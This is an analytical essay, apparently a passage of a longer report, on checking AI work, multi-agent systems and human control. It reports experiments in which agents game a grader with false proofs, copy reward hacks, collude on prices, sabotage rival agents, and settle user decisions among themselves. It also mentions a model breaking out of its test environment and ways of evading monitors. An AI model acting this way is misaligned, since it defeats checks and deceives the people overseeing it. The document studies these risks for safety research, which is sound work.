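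Without a reliable check, a reviewer may fall back on signs of quality such as clear writing, a confident tone and a good record. These signs are useful with human experts, because bluffing convincingly about a difficult subject takes knowledge. They are less useful with language models, which can write just as fluently when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this fluency increases automation bias in medicine, but found no studies that tested this directly.

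Reviewers can sometimes judge work by its results instead. The biologist does not need to understand why a model chose a molecule if the molecule is safe and effective in trials. An economist could ask a model for hundreds of short-term forecasts and score them before trusting its thirty-year plan. But a good record on short-term forecasts is only indirect evidence about the plan.

### Critique, debate and iterated amplification

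AI can also help people review work they could not check alone. The simplest method is critique, in which a model looks for errors and a person checks the ones it reports. Checking one objection is usually much easier than checking the whole work. A mathematician might need a month to verify a long proof but only ten minutes to confirm that one line divides by zero.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) automates more of this process. One component divides a solution into parts and suggests possible errors, and another checks each one, in some tests by taking 16 votes. Dividing solutions into finer parts at first helped the system reject a larger share of the wrong ones, but the improvement then levelled off. The researchers limited how many correct solutions the system could reject, because it could otherwise catch every error simply by rejecting everything.

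In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the person may learn about flaws that they would have missed and that a single adviser would not have mentioned. But the more persuasive side may win even when it is wrong, and neither model can point out an error that both have missed.

In iterated amplification, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer or check into easier ones, gives these to AI assistants, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to do what the person and the assistants did together. That model becomes the assistant for the next round, in which the person can take on harder questions. Genewein and colleagues mention this method as a possible way to make AI more capable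 while keeping it aligned with what people want.

The experiment on 122 low-confidence questions offers some support for dividing the work. When people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers, they did not show the same pattern, in which the AI's advice helped when it was right but not when it was wrong. But the experiment tested only one round of division, not repeated training. Iterated amplification also requires people to judge a whole from its parts, and some errors appear only in how the parts fit together.

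The main objection to all three methods is that the assistant may have the same blind spots as the author. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics questions, each assessed by eight AI judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. If the judges' errors had been independent and every wrong answer equally convincing, about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but a third were. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference to the final results, much as adding voters does little for a group when their errors are correlated.

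However, on a set of graduate-level science questions, taking nine judgements improved the results by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on how many answers the system could choose from. So whether more AI reviewers help has to be measured for each kind of task. Iyengar proposes doing this with a small set of answers that people have already marked. In the tests, a planning method that used such a set chose how much to generate and how much to check nearly as well as the best choice in hindsight. Assuming that errors were independent made its choices worse.

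The biologist could use the same idea by secretly adding molecules of known toxicity to the list. If the AI reviewer and the person using it both missed the toxic ones, the biologist would have reason to trust their other verdicts less. This check works only for kinds of mistake that people already know about. A laboratory test is more informative because it provides new evidence that does not depend on what the models learned in training.

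### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty of evaluating AI the "Evaluation Problem". To keep improving AI, developers need frequent, accurate measurements of its general intelligence. These measurements have to work for systems that outperform people and be available as quickly as the systems improve. Nobody yet knows how to meet all these requirements. Without such measurements, progress could stall, or AI could get better at satisfying the tests while its real abilities stay the same or decline.

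Powerful systems make the problem worse because they search so thoroughly. When a system generates millions of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects for whatever the scorer overrates as well as for good work. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, the answer that a combined set of verifiers scored highest was right 86% to 93% of the time in mathematics, but only about 43% of the time on the science questions, which was worse than using a single AI judge.

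Mistakes can also accumulate when a system builds on its own accepted work. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery through AI, describes how false results can enter a system's store of knowledge and influence what it generates next, so that it repeats and reinforces the error. For example, if the biologist's library contained a toxic molecule labelled as safe, later projects might start from it. The study also finds that verification limits discovery when checking results takes far more resources than generating them.

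The developer of a single model also has to score its outputs during training, and if the scoring is faulty, the model will learn the wrong behaviour. A system of models has more places where people can inspect the work, but it may also produce far more work than they can inspect.

Genewein and colleagues discuss two kinds of solution. AI could create new tests automatically, for example when one system sets problems for another or when systems compete. Such tests can get harder as the systems improve, but it is unclear how a practical set of them could measure general intelligence. Alternatively, developers could judge AI by its contribution to an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. This would be closer to what people care about, but the feedback would be rare, slow and noisy. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether the evaluation problem will stop progress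 towards superintelligence or only slow it down.

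## Whether splitting the work keeps people in charge

A system of models gives people more places to inspect the work and step in than a single model does. Whether this makes the system easier to control depends on what "control" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

Keeping people in charge can mean letting them choose goals, as when a biologist decides to look for a drug against a parasite rather than a more profitable drug. It can also mean that people catch errors, such as a toxic molecule on the shortlist. It may also mean that they can stop the system, which requires both a way to halt it and a way to manage without it. People can have one kind of control without the others. A hospital may choose what its scheduling software should achieve and be free to switch it off, but be unable to do so in practice because it has dismissed the staff who used to do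 the scheduling.

### The argument for control

Drexler intended his theory of AI services as an argument about safety as well as capability. In Drexler's view, dividing AI into services makes it relatively manageable to deal with what AI systems might choose to do, and draws attention to what people might choose to do with them. The case for control rests on four premises:

1. Models that do bounded tasks need no lasting goals.
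2. People can read the work that passes between models.
3. Separate models can check one another.
4. People can refuse an output or stop the system.

Bounded tasks leave the choice of goals to people. Readable messages and separate checkers help people catch errors, and the power to refuse lets them stop the work. Drexler thought these features would reduce the problem of controlling powerful AI without solving it. He also expected that AI services would help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later clarification that he assumes, rather than disputes, the importance of concerns about agents.

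### Bounded tasks and lasting goals

An AI with a lasting goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it cannot pursue the goal while switched off. A translation system has no such reason, since nothing that happens after it finishes can make the translation better or worse. Drexler adds that if developers train the system for both quality and efficiency, they will favour versions that use all their computation for translating. The system also doesn't need to be able to redesign itself, so developers can test a stable product before they release it.

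*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives two reasons to expect people to want AIs that act by themselves. The first is economic. Such an AI does not have to wait for a person, so whoever uses it can outcompete those who approve every step. The second is that acting makes an AI more capable. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and when to look something up, while a model that only answers questions has to work with whatever it receives. Today's agents support much of this argument, since they do better when they can search, run programs and test their own work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, says companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them.

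A request for advice could also turn an AI into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most useful, so the best plan may be to let the AI pursue the goal itself. If the biologist asked how to eliminate the parasite, the model might recommend giving it the laboratory's purchasing account. The biologist could still refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

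A defender of bounded tasks can reply that a model can work on a long task without having a lasting goal. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on the fluid-motion problem for 88 hours, but the task still had an end. Gwern's argument gives companies much more reason to let models choose their own steps than to want models that choose their own goals or carry on after the work is done.

But some valuable work, such as defending a computer network or controlling a parasite, has no natural end. An orchestrator could turn this work into an endless series of bounded tasks. Each model would stop when it had scored its molecules or ordered its tests, while the orchestrator's records carried the goal from one task to the next. The system would then have a lasting goal even if none of the other models did.

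Limiting a model's task also does not limit how the model does it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a bounded task but broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Its testers had not intended this. Bounding tasks therefore gives people more reason to trust a model with one narrow job than to trust the orchestrator that decides what the jobs are.

### Work that people can read

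Inside a single network, intermediate results are long lists of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Models that exchange text leave a record, so the biologist can see, for example, that the orchestrator gave the toxicity model the wrong dose. Drexler argued that a system can be transparent in this way even if nobody understands how its components work.

People overseeing many agents may have too much to read. If 10,000 agents each wrote 1,000 words an hour for 88 hours, they would produce 880 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 29 years to read them all.

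Reading a random sample of the messages is a reasonable way to find out how a system usually behaves, but a poor way to catch a single harmful act. A person who reads 1% of the messages has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a bad habit that appears in 300 of them, but only a 1% chance of seeing a single message that orders a dangerous chemical.

People can instead read only the messages that matter most, such as plans, purchases and requests for more access. This is manageable if they know in advance where the danger will be. They could also have an AI read everything and report what looks suspicious, but then their ability to catch errors would depend on whether one model can reliably check another.

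### Models that check one another

Companies hire outside auditors partly because outsiders have less reason to hide fraud. Separate models could check each other's work in a similar way. Drexler argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that developers can easily disrupt it. A model can keep a flaw in another's work hidden only if no other checker reveals it, and developers can reward checkers for revealing it.

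However, models can miss the same flaw without colluding, as the AI judges did when they accepted many of the same wrong answers in mathematics. Copies of one model may also share unwanted aims picked up in training, and so could work towards the same bad result without communicating.

Using models from competing companies should help. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam says he would like AI developers "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Rival companies have less reason to hide one another's failures, and their models differ more than copies of one model do. But the models learn from much of the same public text, and in the tests of mixed teams, three model families counted as fewer than three independent members.

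### The power to refuse

Drexler expected people to keep the most important decisions. He accepted that competition would push them to let AI make decisions where speed is essential, as in driving a car. But he thought quality usually mattered more than speed in strategic planning. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest it to a person, who would lose little by taking time to choose. He added that senior decision makers would probably want to keep their authority.

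But human review takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. If each job needs three hours of review before the next can begin, a competitor that does the same work without review finishes each job three hours sooner.

| Time the AI needs for a job | Time with review | Jobs the competitor finishes in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 13 hours | 1.3 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 |
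| 6 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes | 31 |

Better models also give a company less reason to pay for review. If an output contains a harmful error with probability *p*, the reviewer catches a share *d* of these errors, and each would cost the company *L*, then review pays for itself only if it costs less than:

*pdL*

If the error rate is 1%, each error costs a company $10,000, and a reviewer catches half of the errors, a review is worth $50 to the company on average. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the review is worth $5, and a company that pays $20 for it would save money by stopping. That could be sensible if the company bore the whole loss. But if each error also cost other people $90,000, the review would be worth $50 to everyone together, and the company would have a reason to drop it too early.

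It might also keep the review because customers or regulators expect one, but give the reviewer a minute for work that needs an hour. Reviewers who approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do with individual requests, can be legally responsible for the results without having much control over them.

A rule that applied to all competitors could remove much of this pressure, as could making companies pay for the harm they cause others. Both are harder to enforce across borders. Drexler also suggested reducing the burden of oversight by distinguishing taking part in the work from guiding and monitoring it. People could guide and monitor fast AI research from outside without approving each step. They could still set the direction and stop the work, but they would catch fewer individual errors themselves.

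### What changes when the intelligence is a group

In *AGIs as Collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered a group of AIs that are all generally intelligent, may start as copies of one another, and could each have large-scale goals. Such a group lacks most of the protection offered by limited services. He compared how four properties relevant to safety would differ between the group and a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work.

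A group of specialised models might be easier to understand than a single model because its members need a common language. People could limit how much the models send one another, which might make them focus on what matters most. But a tight limit could also lead them to compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who does not know how to decode it.

A group is also more flexible than a single network, whose parts develop together in training and fit together closely. The group can reorganise itself as it works, which could make it easier for people to improve, but it could also change its structure in ways nobody had approved. This now looks more realistic than it did in 2020, since Mollick reports that newer models have learned to organise groups of agents by themselves.

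A group of agents may be harder to retrain than a single AGI. Developers can train a single AGI on a new goal, but when a group fails at a shared task, the developers may not know which agent to correct. One agent's attempt to learn a useful skill might disrupt the others at first, and that agent would then learn from the group's lower score to stop trying.

Ngo thought a group would probably pursue goals less consistently than a single AGI, because its members' goals might differ. But competition between members could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, and their disagreements might do little to protect people, just as disagreements among humans do little to protect chimpanzees.

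He concluded that how developers train the members would probably matter more than whether they built one AGI or a group. This is a good reason to be cautious about treating division as a safety measure in itself. A group of well-trained models may be safer than a badly trained single one, but comparing the two would be a poor test of the effect of dividing the work.

### The case for governing one model

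A single model gives a regulator one system to test and one developer to hold responsible. When a system uses several models, each must be safe both on its own and in combination with the others. If the system has ten components and each has two versions in use, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a supplier can add more by releasing an update. Narrow models may need fewer tests individually, as Quirke and colleagues argue, but those tests can miss problems that arise only when the models work together.

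Responsibility is also harder to assign when the work is split, because more people could be at fault than if one model had done it all. Suppose a drug harms patients because a toxicity model had never seen a similar molecule. The model attached a warning to its score, but the orchestrator passed on only the score, and the biologist trusted it. The toxicity model's developer, the orchestrator's developer and the biologist could each blame the others with some justification.

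But most of these advantages come from having one owner rather than one model, since a company that runs every model in a group can also test the group, answer for it and shut it down.

Even if each product used only one model, the world would still have many. For there to be only one, somebody would have to stop everyone else from building a rival. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about three proposals discussed in the industry for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning the chips that run AI. Such a world might be simple to govern, but only for whoever controlled the firm. A flaw in the firm's model could also affect everyone at once, and no other developer would have an equally capable model to detect it.

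### Many owners and the risk of misuse

Naam prefers the risks of many models to those of one. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026), he contrasts a "Singleton" world, in which safety depends on the design of one extremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" world, in which nearly everyone has access to powerful AI and people can use it to limit one another's power. He admits that a plural world would have accidents and deliberate misuse. But he points out that concentrated power caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He therefore thinks anyone who favours a single AI has to provide very strong evidence.

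A reader of the essay objected that diversity is not always good, and compared it to a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Having more suppliers gives a malicious person more chances, even if each supplier is careful. If each of 20 models refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, independently of the others, someone who tries them all has about an 18% chance of getting an answer. The person could also split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and give each to a different company's model, so no company would see enough to refuse. Dividing the work would then make it harder for people to notice what the system as a whole was doing.

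The same arithmetic applies to accidents, since twenty independently built models provide twenty separate chances for something to go badly wrong. Running twenty copies of one model avoids this because the copies mostly have the same flaws, but that also makes them bad at checking each other. It is therefore hard to add independent checkers without also adding independent sources of danger.

Naam replies that wide access gives defenders better tools, and that the restrictions people propose to prevent misuse could lead to totalitarianism. His argument works best where defenders have time to respond. When AI finds a flaw in software, its maintainers may be able to release a fix before anyone attacks, although Project Glasswing's backlog is a reason to doubt they always will. A released virus would be much harder to contain, however many AIs were working on the problem. Naam says he would reconsider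 his preference if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with supporters of tighter control is therefore partly about how much harm one model could do before others could stop it.

### What Altman and Microsoft propose

Altman argued for many AIs in an October 2026 interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He thinks society is robust because many people cooperate and keep one another in check. He had worried that AI would lead towards one centralised mind, but now thinks teams of agents that check and compete with one another are a more promising direction.

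A trillion AIs would not necessarily be independent, though. If they were copies of a few models owned by a few companies, they could share the same flaws, and those companies could change them all at once. The comparison with society therefore depends on the number of developers and owners as well as the number of AIs. Altman also said that people would eventually need real confidence that the models were aligned with those running them and wanted humans to stay in control.

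A month later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes the proposal's principles that the limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. He calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too strong if somebody independent can refuse permission, but a developer that judges its own safeguards could keep raising the limit.

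The proposed measure also works poorly for systems of many models. Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Ten thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, even if together they can solve a problem that one copy could not. A limit on each model's perplexity would therefore not prevent a collective superintelligence. Preventing one would require a separate limit on what groups of models can do, or on how many may work together.

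In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposes a set of systems that focus on particular problems and have restricted autonomy. He calls this "humanist superintelligence", and expects superintelligence in a single field, such as medicine, to be easier to contain and align than one that can do everything.

His example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the comparison favours the system. MAI-DxO is software that prompts general models to play several medical roles. Its specialisation comes from that software, and someone with access to the underlying models could use them for other work. It is therefore a better example of how to restrict the use of a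 general model than of the safety of a model that knows only medicine.

Suleyman acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together. Unless they do, competition puts pressure on developers to loosen restrictions on autonomy, just as it puts pressure on them to reduce human review.

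### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

An argument about whether people should keep these decisions at all became public in November 2026. In a lecture that October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry, where he said people largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged his audience to reject the consensus, and published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

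In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), the news site Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning is that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing it control may seem irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

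Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead scientific projects and give orders to human researchers. This would reverse the roles in the drug example, with the AI as the orchestrator and the biologist receiving the bounded tasks.

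Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Neither man named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

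Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, for example to limit job losses or to keep AI from building more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

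He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him. The criticism has some force, since these companies all sell agents that do more and more work without approval, but it does not settle which decisions people should keep.

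Connor Williams was not convinced by Amodei's denial. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), he argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports the idea. The estimate comes from *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay she wrote three weeks after moving to San Francisco, so it is better evidence that the view exists than of how common it is. One employee of a large AI company told her that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option after superintelligence.

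Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful because it separates choosing goals from checking every step. People can let a car drive itself and still decide where it goes. The distinction is less clear when a task requires deciding what matters. An AI that designs a cancer drug by itself may have to weigh a longer life against worse side effects, or a better drug against one that more patients can afford. People could make those choices in advance, but only if they foresee them.

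A society could also hand over much of its government one task at a time. Separate systems might decide who gets a loan, which patients a hospital treats first and where the police patrol. Each would have a limited task and an official who could overrule it, yet together they would shape people's lives as much as many laws do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar loss of control, in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. They might keep the formal right to choose goals and stop each system but not know when to use it.

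## How groups of agents behave, and safeguards aimed at the group

A group of agents can do things that nobody told any of them to do. Suppose the biologist runs twenty agents on the drug project. One gets a molecule accepted after skipping a slow toxicity check, and the others copy its method. All twenty need the same simulation server, so each keeps resubmitting its jobs to get ahead of the rest. The suppliers' agents watch one another's prices for chemicals and stop undercutting them. No agent checks how the drug would interact with other medicines, because each treats that as another's job. Every one of these agents may have passed its safety tests when working alone.

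Groups of agents caused security incidents in 2026 by coordinating in ways their developers had not intended, as Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Experiments are more useful for finding the causes, because researchers can repeat them and change one condition at a time.

### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

In September 2026, six researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of how a swarm of agents collaborates on mathematics. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, ranging from simple problems to open ones. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of every proof the grading software had accepted. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that cheating would earn no credit. Once the software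 had accepted a proof, no other agent could get credit for that problem.

In 57 minutes the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one found a flaw in the grading software and used it to pass a false proof. The library made the method available to all the agents, and within 27 minutes they had used it to pass the remaining 34 problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives the share of agents that behaved in each way.

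| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated and dismissed the rules | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62% |

Some of the agents that gave in and cheated had seen false proofs pass and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others had kept losing problems to cheating agents while they worked on real proofs. Copying and competition reinforced each other, since every false proof showed other agents how to cheat and left fewer problems for honest agents to solve.

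A quarter of the swarm recognised the problem. The objectors warned their peers, reported the flaw and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats, and one stopped work in protest. But they had no way to remove a false proof from the library, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over.

The same thing happened in other independent runs. The researchers do not think repairing the flaw would be enough, because agents can look for new ones faster and more persistently than people can fix them. They compare the library to a shared resource such as a fishing ground, which communities can manage with agreed rules and gradually increasing penalties. They also point out that the library let honest agents discover the fraud. Closing the library would have removed that check, but each agent would then have had to find the flaw for itself or hear about it in a message.

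### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied copying separately from competition in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty and always failed correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

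When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs and whether the system had accepted each one. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected program how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

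Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating did not always carry over from one problem to the next.

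Even when working alone, 30 of 68 agents cheated if the instructions mentioned that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and made it impossible to pass the tests honestly, so the percentages do not predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They are much better evidence that the same model can behave very differently once it sees that other agents' cheats were accepted.

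### Keeping prices up without talking

Anthropic tested tacit agreement with a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about the wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

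Simple arithmetic shows why no conversation is necessary. Suppose four sellers pay $10 for an item and all charge $14. With 100 customers in each round, each seller gets 25 of them and earns $100. A seller that charges $13.99 gets all 100 customers and earns $399, but the others can see this and cut their prices in the next round. If they cut them to $10 for good, nobody earns anything afterwards, and the seller would have done better to keep the high price for four rounds. In general, if another round follows with probability *d*, then *n* sellers can each do at least as well by keeping the high price when:

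*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With three sellers, *d* must be at least 67%, and with eight, at least 87.5%. Collusion should therefore be harder to maintain in larger groups, though Anthropic reports it across groups of three to eight.

Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also end up with equal prices if they competed hard. Anthropic does not state how far above cost the prices stayed in the version without a private channel. Similar agents also do not always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the others, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

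Competition for a shared resource can also leave everyone worse off. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Asking more often is a reasonable way for a single agent to get a place in the queue, but it fails when every agent does it. Copies of a model are especially likely to all do this because they tend to make the same choices.

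### Three agents with conflicting instructions

In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

The three agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Nobody had told them to attack anything. The conflict arose because each agent was following an ordinary instruction on a machine it shared with the others.

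The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, either one agent took control by force or the conflict did not end. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview reached a settlement within two hours, but not always a truce. In some runs, an agent won by force and later restored the others' access. Mythos 5 agents did this too, so the model's high truce rate does not mean that they avoided sabotage. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action sooner.

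A truce can also leave people with less control over the result. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which version ran fastest and agreed to keep the winner. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents then abandoned what their users had asked for. This was better than sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that their users should have made.

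### What a person in the loop might have changed

Most of these experiments ran without human review, so they are weak evidence against systems that include people. In the DeepMind study, a person who read the first complaint could have paused the run. In the conflicting-instructions test, asking the users one question might have ended the conflict before any sabotage began. The experiments suggest that useful human review includes a channel for agents to report problems and someone who reads the reports and has the power to stop the group.

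The reviewer would also have to be quick. Someone who looked at the mathematics once an hour could have missed all 27 minutes of cheating and found 71 proofs already accepted. Reviewing each agent separately might miss a pattern in prices, because each price would look reasonable until it was compared with the others. A seller's owner might even notice the pattern and approve, since the owner makes more money and customers pay more.

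Vaid's experiment with the AI reviewer suggests that rejecting a bad output may not stop other agents from learning from it. The biologist might reject a molecule because an agent skipped the toxicity check, but leave the agent's work in a folder where the other agents could read it and learn the shortcut. Deleting rejected work might prevent this, but Vaid leaves that for future research. Deletion would also remove a record that agents and people could use to recognise the same mistake later.

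### Markets designed for safety

Anderson argues that a group can lack the safety properties of its members and have dangerous abilities that none of them has. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose adding safeguards to the environment where agents interact, which they picture as a market where agents buy and sell services.

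A closed market would have no connection to the internet, real money or infrastructure such as power grids. This is the safest kind, but its agents could do little of value. A semi-open market would let information and payments through a few monitored gates, and people would check important outputs before they took effect. For example, the biologist's agents could hire a toxicity model inside the market without approval, but an order for chemicals would have to wait at a gate for a person to check it.

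Each agent would have a permanent digital identity tied to a legal owner, and any agents it created would have the same tie. A good record would give an agent access to more important jobs. For risky jobs, it would also have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose cheating earns *g* and the overseer catches a share *q* of cheats. A bond of *B* makes cheating unprofitable on average only if:

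*qB* > *g*

If cheating earns $1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in ten, the bond has to be more than $10,000.

The market would keep a log of every transaction and decision for audits. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if anyone altered an old entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back through several agents to the decision that caused it. This would help when responsibility is spread across many agents, because investigators could see what each one had done even if none had seen the whole plan.

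Tomašev and colleagues also suggest small taxes on transactions and automatic circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when something unusual happens. At a tenth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million job requests would have cost $2,400, while an agent that asked once a minute for 12 hours would have paid 72 cents. A fee could also discourage useful messages, so it would make sense to exempt warnings. In the DeepMind study, the rate of accepted proofs almost doubled once the cheating began. A circuit breaker triggered by that increase could have given somebody time to read the complaints, although it might also have stopped a swarm that had made a real breakthrough.

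Each measure in this scheme can be imperfect, as long as the measures fail in different situations. That is a reason to run the overseer and the traders on different models, and Anderson recommends that monitors come from different model families.

### Cost, evasion and enforcement

Tomašev and colleagues raise many of the objections themselves. Safety checks use computing power and slow agents down, so careful agents may lose customers to cheaper ones. Safety certificates could help if buyers will pay more for a certified agent, but the risk of a complicated job is hard to estimate in advance.

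Having people check outputs at the gates could be the largest cost. If 10,000 agents each sent one output an hour through a gate, and a person spent five minutes checking each output, the market would need more than 800 people on duty at all times. Reviewers could check only the most important outputs, but somebody would have to decide which those were. Agents might also flood the reviewers with work or manipulate them.

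Agents can evade fixed limits by staying just below them, for example by spreading a burst of trades over several minutes. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the limits secret, as auditors do. But this is unfair to honest owners whose agents are stopped without explanation. Tacit agreement on prices is harder to detect than explicit agreement because it leaves no incriminating messages. Monitors could look for suspicious price patterns, but they would sometimes accuse sellers whose prices matched only because they had the same costs.

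The rules bind only agents inside the market. If the rules are expensive to follow, owners have a reason to let their agents trade elsewhere, so governments would probably have to make participation compulsory and agree on similar standards across borders. Once participation was compulsory, whoever ran the identity register could shut a competitor out of the economy. The paper warns that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take over these central controls and turn them off or use them as weapons.

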